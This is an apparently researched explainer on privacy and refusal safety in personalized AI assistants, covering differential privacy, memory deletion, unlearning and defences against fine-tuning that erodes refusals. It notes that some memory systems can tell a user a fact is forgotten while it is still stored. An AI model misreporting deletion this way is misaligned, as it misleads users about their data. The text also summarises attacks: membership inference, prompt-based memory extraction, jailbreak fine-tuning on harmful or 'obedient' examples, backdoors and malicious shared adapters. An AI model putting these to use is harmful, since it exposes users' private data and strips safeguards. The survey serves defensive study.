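If the whole model runs on the nurse's phone or laptop, the provider never receives his prompts. Such a model is usually smaller and weaker, so many designs keep the profile local and pass difficult requests to the cloud. Lin and colleagues describe HomeLLaMA, a home assistant that updates its user profile locally and sends only the current request to the cloud, after disguising it and asking the user. Ten people used it in a 25-day lab study, which measured how well it personalized its answers. A separate experiment measured what an observer could infer from the disguised commands.

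Local processing doesn't hide the assistant's actions from the services it uses. If the assistant books the nurse a session with an addiction counsellor, the booking service learns about the appointment. Local processing also doesn't protect his data from a colleague who opens his laptop.

Confidential computing lets the large model stay in the data centre. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that keeps its contents encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read them. Before sending any data, the user's device checks a signed report of which software is running inside.

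Lin and colleagues describe Opal, which uses sealed hardware to protect long-term memory. The user's device holds the main key and a counter, while the sealed hardware adds, searches and summarizes notes and removes expired ones. Encryption alone would still let the operator see which record the system reads, and a record read whenever the user asks about money could reveal something about its contents. Opal therefore uses oblivious RAM, a storage method that reshuffles records so that access patterns don't reveal which record the software needed. The counter lets the device detect whether the operator has restored an old copy of the memory.

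The operator can still see the type of each operation and when Opal saves its state. Opal's guarantee doesn't cover hardware side channels, such as timing, and Opal can't stop an operator from switching the service off.

### Training without collecting the data

Federated training takes place on users' devices. Each device downloads the shared model, trains it briefly on local data and sends back only the change in the weights. The server averages the changes, updates the model and starts another round.

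In federated training, the weight updates that devices send can still reveal the text that produced them. With secure aggregation, the devices mask their updates so that the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together, and the server sees only the total. But if a user takes part in one round and drops out of the next while everyone else stays, the difference between the totals may expose that user's contribution. The finished model could also still memorize something the user wrote, which secure aggregation doesn't prevent. Google's Gboard phone keyboard therefore combines federated training with differential privacy and limits how often each device takes part.

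### Testing whether someone's data was used

A model can reveal private information about a person without repeating their words. Suppose a charity trains a model on messages from people recovering from gambling addiction. Anyone who can show that a particular nurse's message was in the training set learns that he gambled.

This kind of attack is called membership inference. *LoRA-Leak* (2025), which collects fifteen such attacks on models fine-tuned with adapters, defines it as a game in which the attacker is given a record and access to the model, and must say whether the record was in the training data. The attacker usually computes a score, such as how confidently the model predicts the text, and answers "yes" when the score exceeds a threshold. This works because models tend to be more confident about text they were trained on.

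The attack also works on data in a prompt. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) put one private example in a GPT-3 prompt and compared the model's confidence on that example with its confidence on 50 others. Over 100 trials, the attack had an average AUC of 0.84. AUC is the chance that an example in the prompt gets a higher score than one outside it, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is a perfect score. GPT-3 is now very old, but the result shows that data can leak from a shared assistant's prompt even if the model was never trained on it.

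Attackers can sometimes get the text itself. Lin and colleagues cite MEXTRA, an attack that used only prompts to extract private interactions from two agent memory designs. Adding noise during training can't prevent this, because the agent reads the memories directly. The remedy is to store each user's memories separately and check who is asking before retrieving anything.

### Differential privacy

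Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of training. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With δ at zero and ε at 1, adding or removing a record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε at 8, the limit is almost 3,000 times, which is a weak formal guarantee. δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of people. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that privacy losses add up when a developer reuses the same data, and that later computation on the result can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

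The standard training method, DP-SGD, adds two steps to ordinary training. For each record i, the program computes a gradient g_i, the list of changes to the weights that would improve the model on that record. It then clips the gradient, shrinking it if its length exceeds a bound C:

ḡ_i = g_i · min(1, C / ‖g_i‖)

Next it adds the clipped gradients, adds random noise, and divides by the number of records n:

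average update = (1/n) · [Σ ḡ_i + N(0, σ²C²I)]

N(0, σ²C²I) is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate, where σ is the noise multiplier. Clipping limits how much one record can change the model, and the noise hides a change of that size.

#### One record or one person

Many systems protect only single records, though the nurse would probably assume that the guarantee covers everything he wrote. If 20 of his messages mention gambling and the guarantee for each has an ε of 1, the general guarantee for all 20 together has an ε of 20. The permitted ratio is then about 485 million, which is too high to offer meaningful protection.

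*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to protect all of a person's records together. A developer can limit how many records each person contributes and calculate the privacy guarantee for those records as a group, or can combine each person's gradients and clip the result. For assistants that learn from many chats with the same people, a guarantee for each record means little unless the developer also reports one for each user.

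#### Why the noise suits shared weights

If the clipping bound and noise multiplier are both 1 and every user contributes one clipped update to each step, the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. Averaging over 1,000 users reduces this to 0.001, and averaging over 100,000 reduces it to 0.00001. With only one user, averaging doesn't reduce the noise, so its standard deviation in each coordinate equals the clipping bound, which is the maximum length of the whole update.

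More weights also make the noise larger relative to the signal. If an adapter has a million weights and an update of length 1 spreads evenly over them, each coordinate changes by only 0.001. With 1,000 users, the noise is then as large as the signal, even if all their updates point in the same direction. It is a hundredth of the signal with 100,000 users and a thousand times the signal with one user. More training steps would average out some of the noise, but each step also uses more of the privacy budget.

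A more basic problem with applying this guarantee to one person's adapter is that it requires training to give nearly the same result with or without that person's data. An adapter that met it would barely be personalized.

Joint differential privacy fits the situation better. Under the definition in *Shuffle Private Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022), the nurse's data must have almost no effect on what everyone else receives, but it can freely affect what he receives. *Privacy in Metalearning and Multitask Learning* (2024) describes the usual method, called a billboard algorithm. The server trains a shared component with differential privacy and publishes it to everyone. Each user then adapts it with their own data, without adding noise. In the earlier notation θ_u = θ + Δθ_u, the noise is added to θ but not to the personal correction Δθ_u.

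*Private Model Personalization Revisited* (2025) proves an error bound for a simple model of this type. In this bound, the part of the error due to privacy is inversely proportional to the number of users. Another part depends on how many examples each person has, and adding users does not reduce it.

Joint differential privacy doesn't protect the nurse from someone who gets hold of his adapter, so the adapter needs the same security as his chats. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) replaces each full adapter with a code of eight numbers that controls shared components. The codes are still personal data and need access controls, but they can hold much less private information.

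The guarantee also bounds the worst case, and actual attacks often do less well than it allows. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained adapters with differential privacy and then attacked them. The attack's AUC was 0.512 with ε at 1 and 0.548 with ε at 10, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The stronger protection raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.74 to 13.18. These results are encouraging for looser privacy budgets, though a better attack could still succeed.

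### Private prompts

A developer can also apply differential privacy to a prompt without changing the model's weights. Duan and colleagues proposed two ways to do this, one of which, PromptDPSGD, trains a soft prompt, a short series of numbers that the software puts before the question in place of words. It clips and adds noise as above, but to fewer than 10,000 numbers, so the noise obscures much less of the signal. With ε at 8, accuracy in judging whether film reviews were positive fell from 95.6% to 92.3%. On the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 82.5% to 75.2%.

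PromptPATE works with models that only accept text. The developer writes 200 "teacher" prompts, each containing a different private example, and has the model label public sentences using each prompt. The program counts the votes for each label, adds noise to the totals and discards sentences whose labels vary too much across prompts. A public sentence with its winning label then becomes the example in a new prompt, which contains no private text. With ε at about 0.15, this reached 92.7% accuracy on film reviews, against 95.2% for an ordinary prompt with private examples. The loss was larger for sorting encyclopedia entries by topic, where accuracy fell from 85.6% to 74.6% when the public sentences came from news articles.

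PromptPATE protects the private examples from people who use the final prompt, but not from the provider, whose model has to process all 200 teacher prompts. *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POST, which is designed to protect the examples from the provider too. The provider makes a small imitation of its large model and sends it to the user, who trains a soft prompt on it locally, with or without noise. The provider then uses public data to adjust the prompt until it changes the large model's answers in the same way as it changed the small model's.

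The table shows accuracy on Llama 2, using the better of two public datasets for each POST result.

| Task | No tuning | Large model tuned on the private data | POST without noise | POST with ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78.7% | 94.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| Tweets | 44.5% | 72.0% | 61.2% | 59.6% |
| Opinion phrases | 53.1% | 92.4% | 87.4% | 80.2% |

For reviews and tweets, nearly all of the loss came from moving the prompt between models, and the noise accounted for less than two points. For opinion phrases, the noise accounted for more of the loss than the transfer did. On the film reviews, noise also reduced the AUC of a membership attack on a different model from 0.561 to 0.526.

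These tests measured how well models classify text, so they give little evidence of whether an assistant would still remember that the nurse works nights. The privacy guarantee also applied to single records. If the nurse trained a soft prompt on his own chats, a habit that appears in most of them would get a much weaker guarantee than any one message.

### What a private profile costs

*Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests personalization more directly, adding noise to a user profile before it leaves the device. The user marks each fact as shared or withheld. Shared facts normally pass through unchanged. For each withheld fact, the software picks a broad category, such as a group of occupations, at random from a public list, favouring categories close to the truth. A stronger version also generalizes shared facts that would reveal a withheld one. One user shared the job "cultural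 project manager" but withheld a work history in the same field, so the software released the job only as "managers".

On 500 requests with profiles, the stronger version kept 89% of the shared facts and disclosed at most 35% of the withheld ones. The simpler version kept 98% of the shared facts but usually disclosed more of the withheld ones. Methods that rewrote the entire profile matched the stronger version's disclosure rate only when they kept 18% or less of what users had agreed to share. A competing method, DP-Fusion, did better on free-text profiles when the privacy budget was tight, but its disclosure rate rose to 73% as the budget grew.

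The tested privacy budgets ranged from ε = 2 to ε = 8,192. At the upper end, the mathematical guarantee is meaningless, so the measured disclosure is the only evidence of protection. On a subset of 100 records, another model showed almost no preference between answers based on the private profile and answers based on the original. This may mean that the private profile kept most of the useful information, or that the profile didn't matter much for those requests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether answers use personal facts correctly would need a separate test.

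Noise can also make a profile false. In the same example, the released profile wrongly listed the work history as "clerical support workers". That error is tolerable for a job title, but a randomly altered allergy could be dangerous, so it would be safer to leave such a fact out or share it accurately.

### Following a deletion request

Suppose the nurse changes his mind and wants every trace of his gambling removed. Deleting the chat in which he mentioned it does not necessarily delete a memory ChatGPT made from it, according to the OpenAI help page quoted in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026). For full removal, the user has to delete every source that contains the fact, including archived chats, files and the memory summary, and disconnect any app that holds it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. When a user stops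 ChatGPT from referring to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. Other providers set their own schedules.

A user could also ask the assistant to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests whether memory systems can carry out such a request without anyone editing the stored data by hand. A-MEM, which can overwrite notes but not delete them, nearly always succeeded when users asked it to replace a fact but mostly failed when they asked it to remove one. LightMem updates old entries only in offline batches, which is too late for a request made during a conversation. An assistant could therefore tell a user it has forgotten something that is still stored.

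Copies also make personal data hard to delete. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), one memory can leave traces in raw logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn, shared stores and audit records. *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that most systems treat forgetting as gradual decay, which makes old notes less likely to appear, but the right query can still retrieve them. Even when users delete a note themselves, summaries and numerical search entries made from it can remain.

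*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) isolates this effect by comparing an agent that never saw a fact with one that saw it and then had the source record deleted. The fact could survive in a summary made before the deletion. *MemCut* (2026) uses a harder test, with 456 invented secrets that leave clues across several conversations. After the direct disclosure was deleted, a language model looked through 20 retrieved passages and deleted ten more. A reader given the surviving evidence could still recover 39% to 76% of the secrets, mainly because the search often missed the relevant clues. For the nurse, these clues might be a question about blocking betting sites, a complaint about losing money on Saturdays and a request for a support group's address.

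Deletion works better if the system records where each memory came from. *Stashbird* (2026) keeps a list of the conversations that support every stored fact. When a user deletes a conversation, the software removes it from each list, deletes facts with no remaining support and clears them from the search index. It also withdraws affected summaries from search until it has rewritten them. But if the nurse mentioned gambling in three conversations and deletes one, the other two still support the fact, so he would have to find and delete all three to remove it.

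### Deleting an adapter and unlearning

Training makes deletion harder, and how much harder depends on which weights changed. If the nurse's data trained only his own adapter, the provider can delete that file. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a system built around this idea. The base model and a set of adapters for subjects such as coding contain no user data. Everything learned about a user, including a small personal adapter, sits in a separate folder of about 2 to 5 megabytes.

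To check deletion, Schneider and colleagues compared the system's output without the folder with that of a baseline that had never used it. In tests with two small models and four invented users, between 82% and 89% of the checks passed. They attribute the failures to random variation in the generated text, which is plausible because the system without the folder runs the same weights as the baseline. However, the check can't detect a forgotten backup, and deleting the folder doesn't delete the chats that the provider used to train the adapter. They deliberately kept the adapter small and describe the moderate personalization as a trade-off for easy deletion, but they did not measure how much a larger adapter would have improved personalization.

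If the provider trained the shared weights on a user's chats, it cannot remove their influence by deleting a file. It can retrain the model without that user's data, which is reliable but extremely expensive for a large model. Training separate parts of the model on separate portions of the data from the start reduces the cost, because only one part then needs retraining.

Machine unlearning tries to remove information from a trained model by adjusting its weights instead of retraining it. One approach reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, but this can damage the rest of the model. Approximate methods generally offer no formal guarantee that the information is gone. Lin and colleagues note that mathematical proofs of removal depend on conditions such as strong convexity, which large neural networks do not meet. They also describe a method aimed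 at removing data from both memory and weights. In a medical question-answering test, it reduced retrieval of the deleted material from 100% to zero, but it only suppressed the model's answers without erasing the learned information from the weights.

Unlearning can make the person who asked for it easier to identify. Lin and colleagues cite an analysis in which attackers who could query a model both before and after unlearning were better at identifying members of the training data than attackers who had only the original model. If the nurse's message is all that was removed between two versions, comparing them can expose it. If the provider had trained the shared weights with user-level differential privacy, his data could have changed them only slightly, so there would be less to remove and less for an attacker to find.

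## Fine-tuning on a user's data without weakening refusals

Privacy is one reason to be careful about training on a user's chats. Another is that the training can make a model answer requests it used to refuse, even when the chats contain nothing harmful. Suppose a provider trains an adapter on the nurse's conversations so that it picks up his clinical shorthand and his liking for short answers. The training program looks for the change in weights, Δθ_u, that minimizes

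−Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ_u)

where xᵢ is one of his prompts, aᵢ is the answer the model should learn, and p is the probability that the adapted model gives that answer. The sum covers only his examples. If none of them contains a dangerous request, a model that has stopped refusing such requests can score as well as one that still refuses them. Nothing in the formula protects the refusals.

### How harmless examples do damage

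*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers were. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly, another harmless dataset, had a similar but smaller effect.

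Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, did far more damage than training on harmless data, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 88.8%. With harmless data, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more. The effect of batch size is a concern for personal adapters because one user may supply too few examples for large batches.

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or ordinary examples may reward helpfulness so consistently that the model becomes less likely to refuse. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones using only Llama 2's internal activity. After they fine-tuned the model, the same classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. The model now represented harmful requests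 differently, so they may no longer have triggered refusals. The paper also proves that if harmless prompts partly activate the weights that matter for refusing, training on those prompts will change those weights too.

Qi and colleagues' two models are long out of date, but later work found the same effect. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama and Mistral models on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds. For every pairing of model and dataset, fine-tuning substantially increased, on average, the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled. The researchers then replaced the answers in the data with ones written by the Llama model itself. Training on these did much less damage, which suggests that the harm comes mainly from new content or a new format rather than from the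 training process itself. This is a problem for personalization, because training on the nurse's chats is meant to teach the model something new.

Training many times on a few examples can weaken refusals even more. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey with its own experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran an attack that uses only ten harmless questions and answers. Overtraining on them cut refusals of harmful queries from 74% to 6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 100% to 22% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The test looked for refusal phrases, so it would have counted a garbled answer as a failure to refuse. Still, a developer who makes many training passes over one user's short history could accidentally cause some of the same damage.

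### Before training: choosing the examples

A developer's earliest chance to protect refusals is to screen the data. Qi and colleagues screened 100 of their harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17 of the instructions and 21 of the answers, while a GPT-4 judge gave all 100 the worst rating. Today's classifiers would probably do better than the 2023 tools, but screening can miss data that weakens refusals without containing anything overtly harmful. Neither GPT-4 nor the moderation tools flagged ten other examples that taught the model to see itself as absolutely obedient, and fine-tuning on those raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to 87.3%. A dataset like Alpaca also contains nothing for a screen to flag. Screening also requires a person or program to read the user's chats.

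The developer can also mix in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, so that the model is still trained to refuse. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such pairs to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, which reversed less than half of the increase caused by fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 pairs did no better, with a rate of 22.1%.

Too much refusal training can damage a model's other abilities. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. The success rate on one jailbreak test fell from 18.3% to 0.05%, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. Models trained this way also often refused harmless requests. Adding ordinary examples brought the knowledge score back up, but the jailbreak success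 rate rose to 15.3%.

Training only an adapter on the same safety data worked much better. The jailbreak rate fell to 0.45% and the knowledge score stayed at 53.5%. A provider could therefore train one safety adapter and supply it to everyone. But these results are for the safety adapter alone, and a second adapter trained on a user's chats might undo some of its effect.

Fraser and colleagues' result suggests another option. The shared model could write training answers that follow the nurse's stated preferences, and the adapter could learn from those instead of from his raw chats. This might preserve more refusals, but the adapter would learn only what the shared model can already do when prompted. The developer could therefore skip the training and put the preferences in a profile.

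### During training: limiting what can change

A method called Lisa alternates between training on safety examples and training on the user's data, instead of mixing the two. Li and colleagues tested it in their 2026 survey by adding 200 harmful examples to 2,000 training examples. Harmful outputs fell from 89.0% to 78.5% for the Llama model and from 90.0% to 77.5% for Qwen, with no loss of accuracy on the task. The improvement is consistent, but both models still answered harmfully more than three quarters of the time, so they are not safe to release.

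Other methods restrict the direction in which the weights can move. AsFT checks every training step to keep the update in line with a direction in the weights associated with safety, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026).

SaLoRA puts a permanent filter on the adapter. An ordinary LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a layer's weight matrix W. SaLoRA changes this as follows:

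1. The developer collects about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers and runs them through the original model.
2. For each layer, the software finds the 32 directions that best describe the layer's output on those prompts, and stores them as the columns of a matrix U.
3. It builds a filter, C = I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by C removes whatever lies along the 32 directions.
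4. It uses a small sample of the user's data to choose starting values for B and A.
5. Training adjusts B and A as usual, but their output has to pass through C before it joins the layer's own output.

The adapter can then change the layer's output only in directions that the harmful prompts used little. The filter also hinders ordinary learning, and without the fourth step to offset this, SaLoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA on commonsense questions. The preparation added about seven minutes to a three-hour training run, and the adapter takes up twice the space.

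Li and colleagues, who designed SaLoRA, fine-tuned several models on Alpaca and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to detect unsafe answers to harmful prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 1.4% to 11.7% with ordinary LoRA but only to 2.9% with SaLoRA. For Llama 2 7B, it rose from zero to 23.7% with LoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA.

Li and colleagues, a different group, reran the experiment for their 2026 survey and got a different result. They trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples and counted refusals of 100 harmful queries. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 82% before training, 95% after ordinary LoRA and 99% after SaLoRA. Ordinary LoRA had not reduced the Llama model's refusals, so there was no damage for SaLoRA to prevent. Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 100% before training and 99% after either method.

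When 5% of the training data was harmful, ordinary LoRA left the two models with attack success rates of 96% and 94%. SaLoRA reduced these to 84% and 88%. Its filter blocks 32 directions per layer, which evidently leaves many other ways for the models to learn harmful behaviour.

### After training: correcting the adapter

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, leave training alone and repair the result. Their method, SafeLoRA, relies on the fact that many open models come in two versions: a base model that only predicts text, and an aligned model with further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each layer, the software subtracts one from the other:

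V = W_aligned − W_base

V records what alignment training changed. The software then builds a projection matrix P, which keeps the part of an update that lies in the space V spans and discards the rest:

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

ΔW_new = PΔW, if cos(ΔW, PΔW) < τ

Here ΔW is the adapter's change to that layer. The cosine similarity is 1 when the original and projected updates point the same way and near 0 when they are almost at right angles. If the similarity is below the threshold τ, SafeLoRA replaces the update with its projection. Otherwise it keeps the original update.

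A real layer has millions of weights, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose alignment training moved these two weights in the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the nurse's adapter moves them by u = (1, −0.5).

- The overlap between the two is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2.
- The projection is 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2.
- The original update has length √1.25, or about 1.12, so the cosine similarity is 0.2 / 1.12, or about 0.18.

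With τ at 0.5, the default in the released software, SafeLoRA replaces the update (1, −0.5) with (0.12, 0.16), which is less than a fifth as long. The part it removes, (0.88, −0.66), may have weakened refusals, but it may also have encoded the nurse's clinical shorthand.

Hsu and colleagues offer a formula, VVᵀ / ‖V‖, that is about 250 times faster to compute. It gives the same answer here because v has length 1. In a full layer it isn't a true projection, because it scales each direction by how strongly alignment training changed it. Llama 2 scored 1.055 for harm, on a scale from 1 to 5, after being trained on 100 purely harmful examples and corrected with this formula. About 11% of the layers in Llama 2 needed correction, and up to 35% in Llama 3 8B.

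#### Shrinking the update gradually

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, object that a hard projection can throw away what the adapter learned about its task. Their method keeps the aligned part of an update in full and shrinks the rest. In the two-dimensional example, the share of the remaining part that survives is

1 / (1 + λ), with λ = E_off / (E_safe + 0.05 E_total)

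where each E is a squared length. For the nurse's update, E_safe is 0.04, E_off is 1.21 and E_total is 1.25. This makes λ about 11.8, so only 8% of the off-direction part survives. The new update is about (0.19, 0.11), barely longer than SafeLoRA's.

The two methods differ more when an update lies closer to the safety direction. The table shows both methods applied to four updates, with SafeLoRA's threshold set to 0.5.

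| Cosine similarity to the safety direction | Off-direction part kept by SafeLoRA | Off-direction part kept by CSULoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18, as in the example | 0% | 8% |
| 0.49 | 0% | 28% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.89, for the update (1, 0.5) | 100% | 81% |

SafeLoRA treats two nearly identical updates in opposite ways if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold, while CSULoRA treats them almost the same. In a real layer, CSULoRA compares both the inputs and the outputs of the update with V, which splits the update into four parts. It keeps in full only the part whose inputs and outputs both match V.

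Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two small models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. The table shows how well each model then followed instructions and how often it answered harmful requests.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: instructions followed | Llama 3.2 3B: attack success | Gemma 3 4B: instructions followed | Gemma 3 4B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
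| No fine-tuning | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| SaLoRA | 81.6% | 40.6% | 85.0% | 54.6% |
| SafeLoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

SafeLoRA worked very well on Gemma but not at all on Llama. CSULoRA restored refusals on both, although on Llama it lost about 40% of the adapter's gain in instruction following. These results are strong, but they come from CSULoRA's own designers, who used one random seed and searched for refusal phrases instead of judging whether the answers were harmful. They also gave SaLoRA only 64 safety examples, compared with the roughly 300 that SaLoRA's designers used.

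All of these corrections assume that V captures safety, but V contains everything the model learned in alignment training, including how to follow instructions. A test of instruction following may therefore make methods that preserve V look better than they are, and it may reveal little about whether they would preserve one person's tone or shorthand. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call the safety direction a proxy and cite research that questions whether safety occupies a separate part of the weights.

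### Removing harmful weights

After fine-tuning, Antidote runs harmful examples through the model, scores how much each weight contributes to processing them, and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero in a single step.

In their survey, Li and colleagues tested Antidote on models with a planted backdoor, which made them comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a certain kind of phrase. Antidote cut the attack's success from 84% to 44% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On the base version of the same model, which had no safety training, success rose from 64% to 98%, and compliance without the phrase rose from 4% to 88%. Antidote's pruning had apparently removed what little restraint the model had. SafeLoRA was less erratic on this backdoor, lowering its success by 8 to 26 points on four of five models. Neither test shows how well Antidote would repair the milder damage from harmless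 data.

Which of these defences a developer can use depends mostly on access to the weights.

| Defence | Extra data | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | None | None |
| Mixing in safety examples | Harmful requests with refusals | None |
| Lisa | Safety examples | Control of the training process |
| AsFT | None beyond the safety direction | Control of the training process |
| SaLoRA | About 300 harmful prompts with safe answers | Aligned model, and control of training |
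| SafeLoRA and CSULoRA | None | Adapter, aligned model and base model |
| Antidote | Harmful examples | Finished model |

A company that fine-tunes a closed model through an online service controls only the data, so it can use the first two and has to rely on the provider for anything else.

### Why the studies disagree

Ordinary LoRA raised Llama's refusals from 82% to 95% in the 2026 rerun, although the same kind of training had weakened refusals in earlier tests in 2023 and 2025. Different set-ups probably explain some of the difference. The rerun used 5,000 Alpaca examples, about a tenth of the full dataset. Its Llama model started at 82%, which left room to improve, whereas most of the models in the SaLoRA paper gave almost no unsafe answers to begin with. The rerun also measured refusals, while the SaLoRA paper measured unsafe answers, and an answer can be harmless without containing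 a refusal.

Fraser and colleagues used versions of Alpaca and Dolly without safety-related questions. A version that still contains some of these questions may teach the model to refuse slightly more often.

Chance also affects these results. In the rerun, ordinary LoRA and SaLoRA differed by four queries out of 100 (95% against 99%). In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, the same Llama model trained on the same data for the same time fulfilled between 73% and 82% of harmful requests when only the random seed was deliberately changed in training. Some of that range came from randomness in how the model wrote its answers.

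Studies disagree on how longer training affects safety. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed high with more passes over the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested four models on five datasets and found that safety usually got worse in the first two passes and then recovered. One Qwen model gave harmful answers to 27.0% of unsafe prompts before training and 8.5% after training on school maths problems. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues found the effect of harmless data so inconsistent that they added unsafe examples to get a reliable test.

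The evidence suggests that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals substantially but often doesn't. A provider can't tell in advance which will happen, so it has to test the model it intends to release.

### Measuring safety together with ability

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that even such a test can mislead unless it also measures what the model can still do. They fine-tuned models on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and some then answered everything that way, replying to dangerous requests with a single letter. Llama Guard rated many of these replies unsafe, although they contained no harmful information. On one set of science questions, Qwen's harmfulness score rose to 48.7%, much of which probably reflected lost ability rather than lost safety.

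A defence may also reduce harmful answers by damaging the model. In one of the survey's tests, Antidote lowered a backdoor's success rate by 55 points, but accuracy on the ordinary task also fell, from 48.0% to 37.5%. Li and colleagues suspect that the backdoor failed partly because the whole model had got worse.

The proposed remedy is to choose the adapter's size and the length of training based on accuracy on held-out questions, as a product developer would, and then report that model's accuracy, coherence and safety. Otherwise researchers may compare the safety of models that nobody would want to use.

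By this standard, SafeLoRA's results are mixed. On a set of science problems, the most accurate version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 55.4% with ordinary LoRA and 47.4% with SafeLoRA, while harmful answers fell only from 10.8% to 8.3%. On the school maths problems, SafeLoRA made one Qwen model safer and more accurate. The choice of safety test could also reverse a conclusion. After training on the maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

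Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured coherence by how predictable the text was to GPT-2, an older model. This catches gibberish, but it could penalize an adapter that had correctly learned the nurse's clipped notes. A personalized model should be tested on personalization quality, but the experiments above tested commonsense questions, science, maths and instruction following instead. How much of a user's style these defences would remove is still unknown. A full evaluation would measure personalization quality, harmful answers and needless refusals for the same adapter, and the developer would have to repeat it after compressing the model.

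### Adapters from other people

People also share adapters, and a user might download one meant to give a model a better bedside manner or a favourite author's style. An adapter is a file of numbers, so the user can't tell what it does by reading it. Its maker may have accidentally removed the model's refusals, or hidden a behaviour that appears only in certain circumstances.

Testing an adapter on ordinary tasks will not reveal whether it weakens refusals. In their survey, Li and colleagues combined a useful adapter with a malicious one. Accuracy on the useful task changed by about one percentage point or less, but Qwen's refusal rate on a jailbreak test fell from at least 98% to about 10%. SafeLoRA, a defence, reduced the attack's success rate by at most four percentage points.

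Inspecting an adapter's weights may help in some cases. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for one small Llama model and summarized the size, shape and direction of their weight changes. A classifier perfectly separated the healthy adapters in its test set from those trained towards bad behaviour. When Paul applied a classifier to harmful adapters made by a different method, it failed completely, ranking every one of them as healthier than those it had learned to detect. These adapters had also broken the model's ability to write, so they were an unrealistic threat, but the result suggests that a scanner may miss harmful adapters made by any method it wasn't trained on.

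It is safer to accept adapters only from a known source that documents the training data. It is also safer to test the exact combination of model and adapters that will be used, because two adapters that each pass safety tests alone can still fail them together.

### When a profile is the safer choice

If the information a system needs fits in a sentence, a profile is usually safer than an adapter. "Wants brief answers in clinical language" gives the nurse most of what he asked for without changing any weights, so the shared model keeps its safety training. A profile still carries some risk because context in a prompt can influence which requests a model answers. No study described here directly compares how profiles and adapters affect refusals, so the case for profiles is that they are much easier to inspect and undo.

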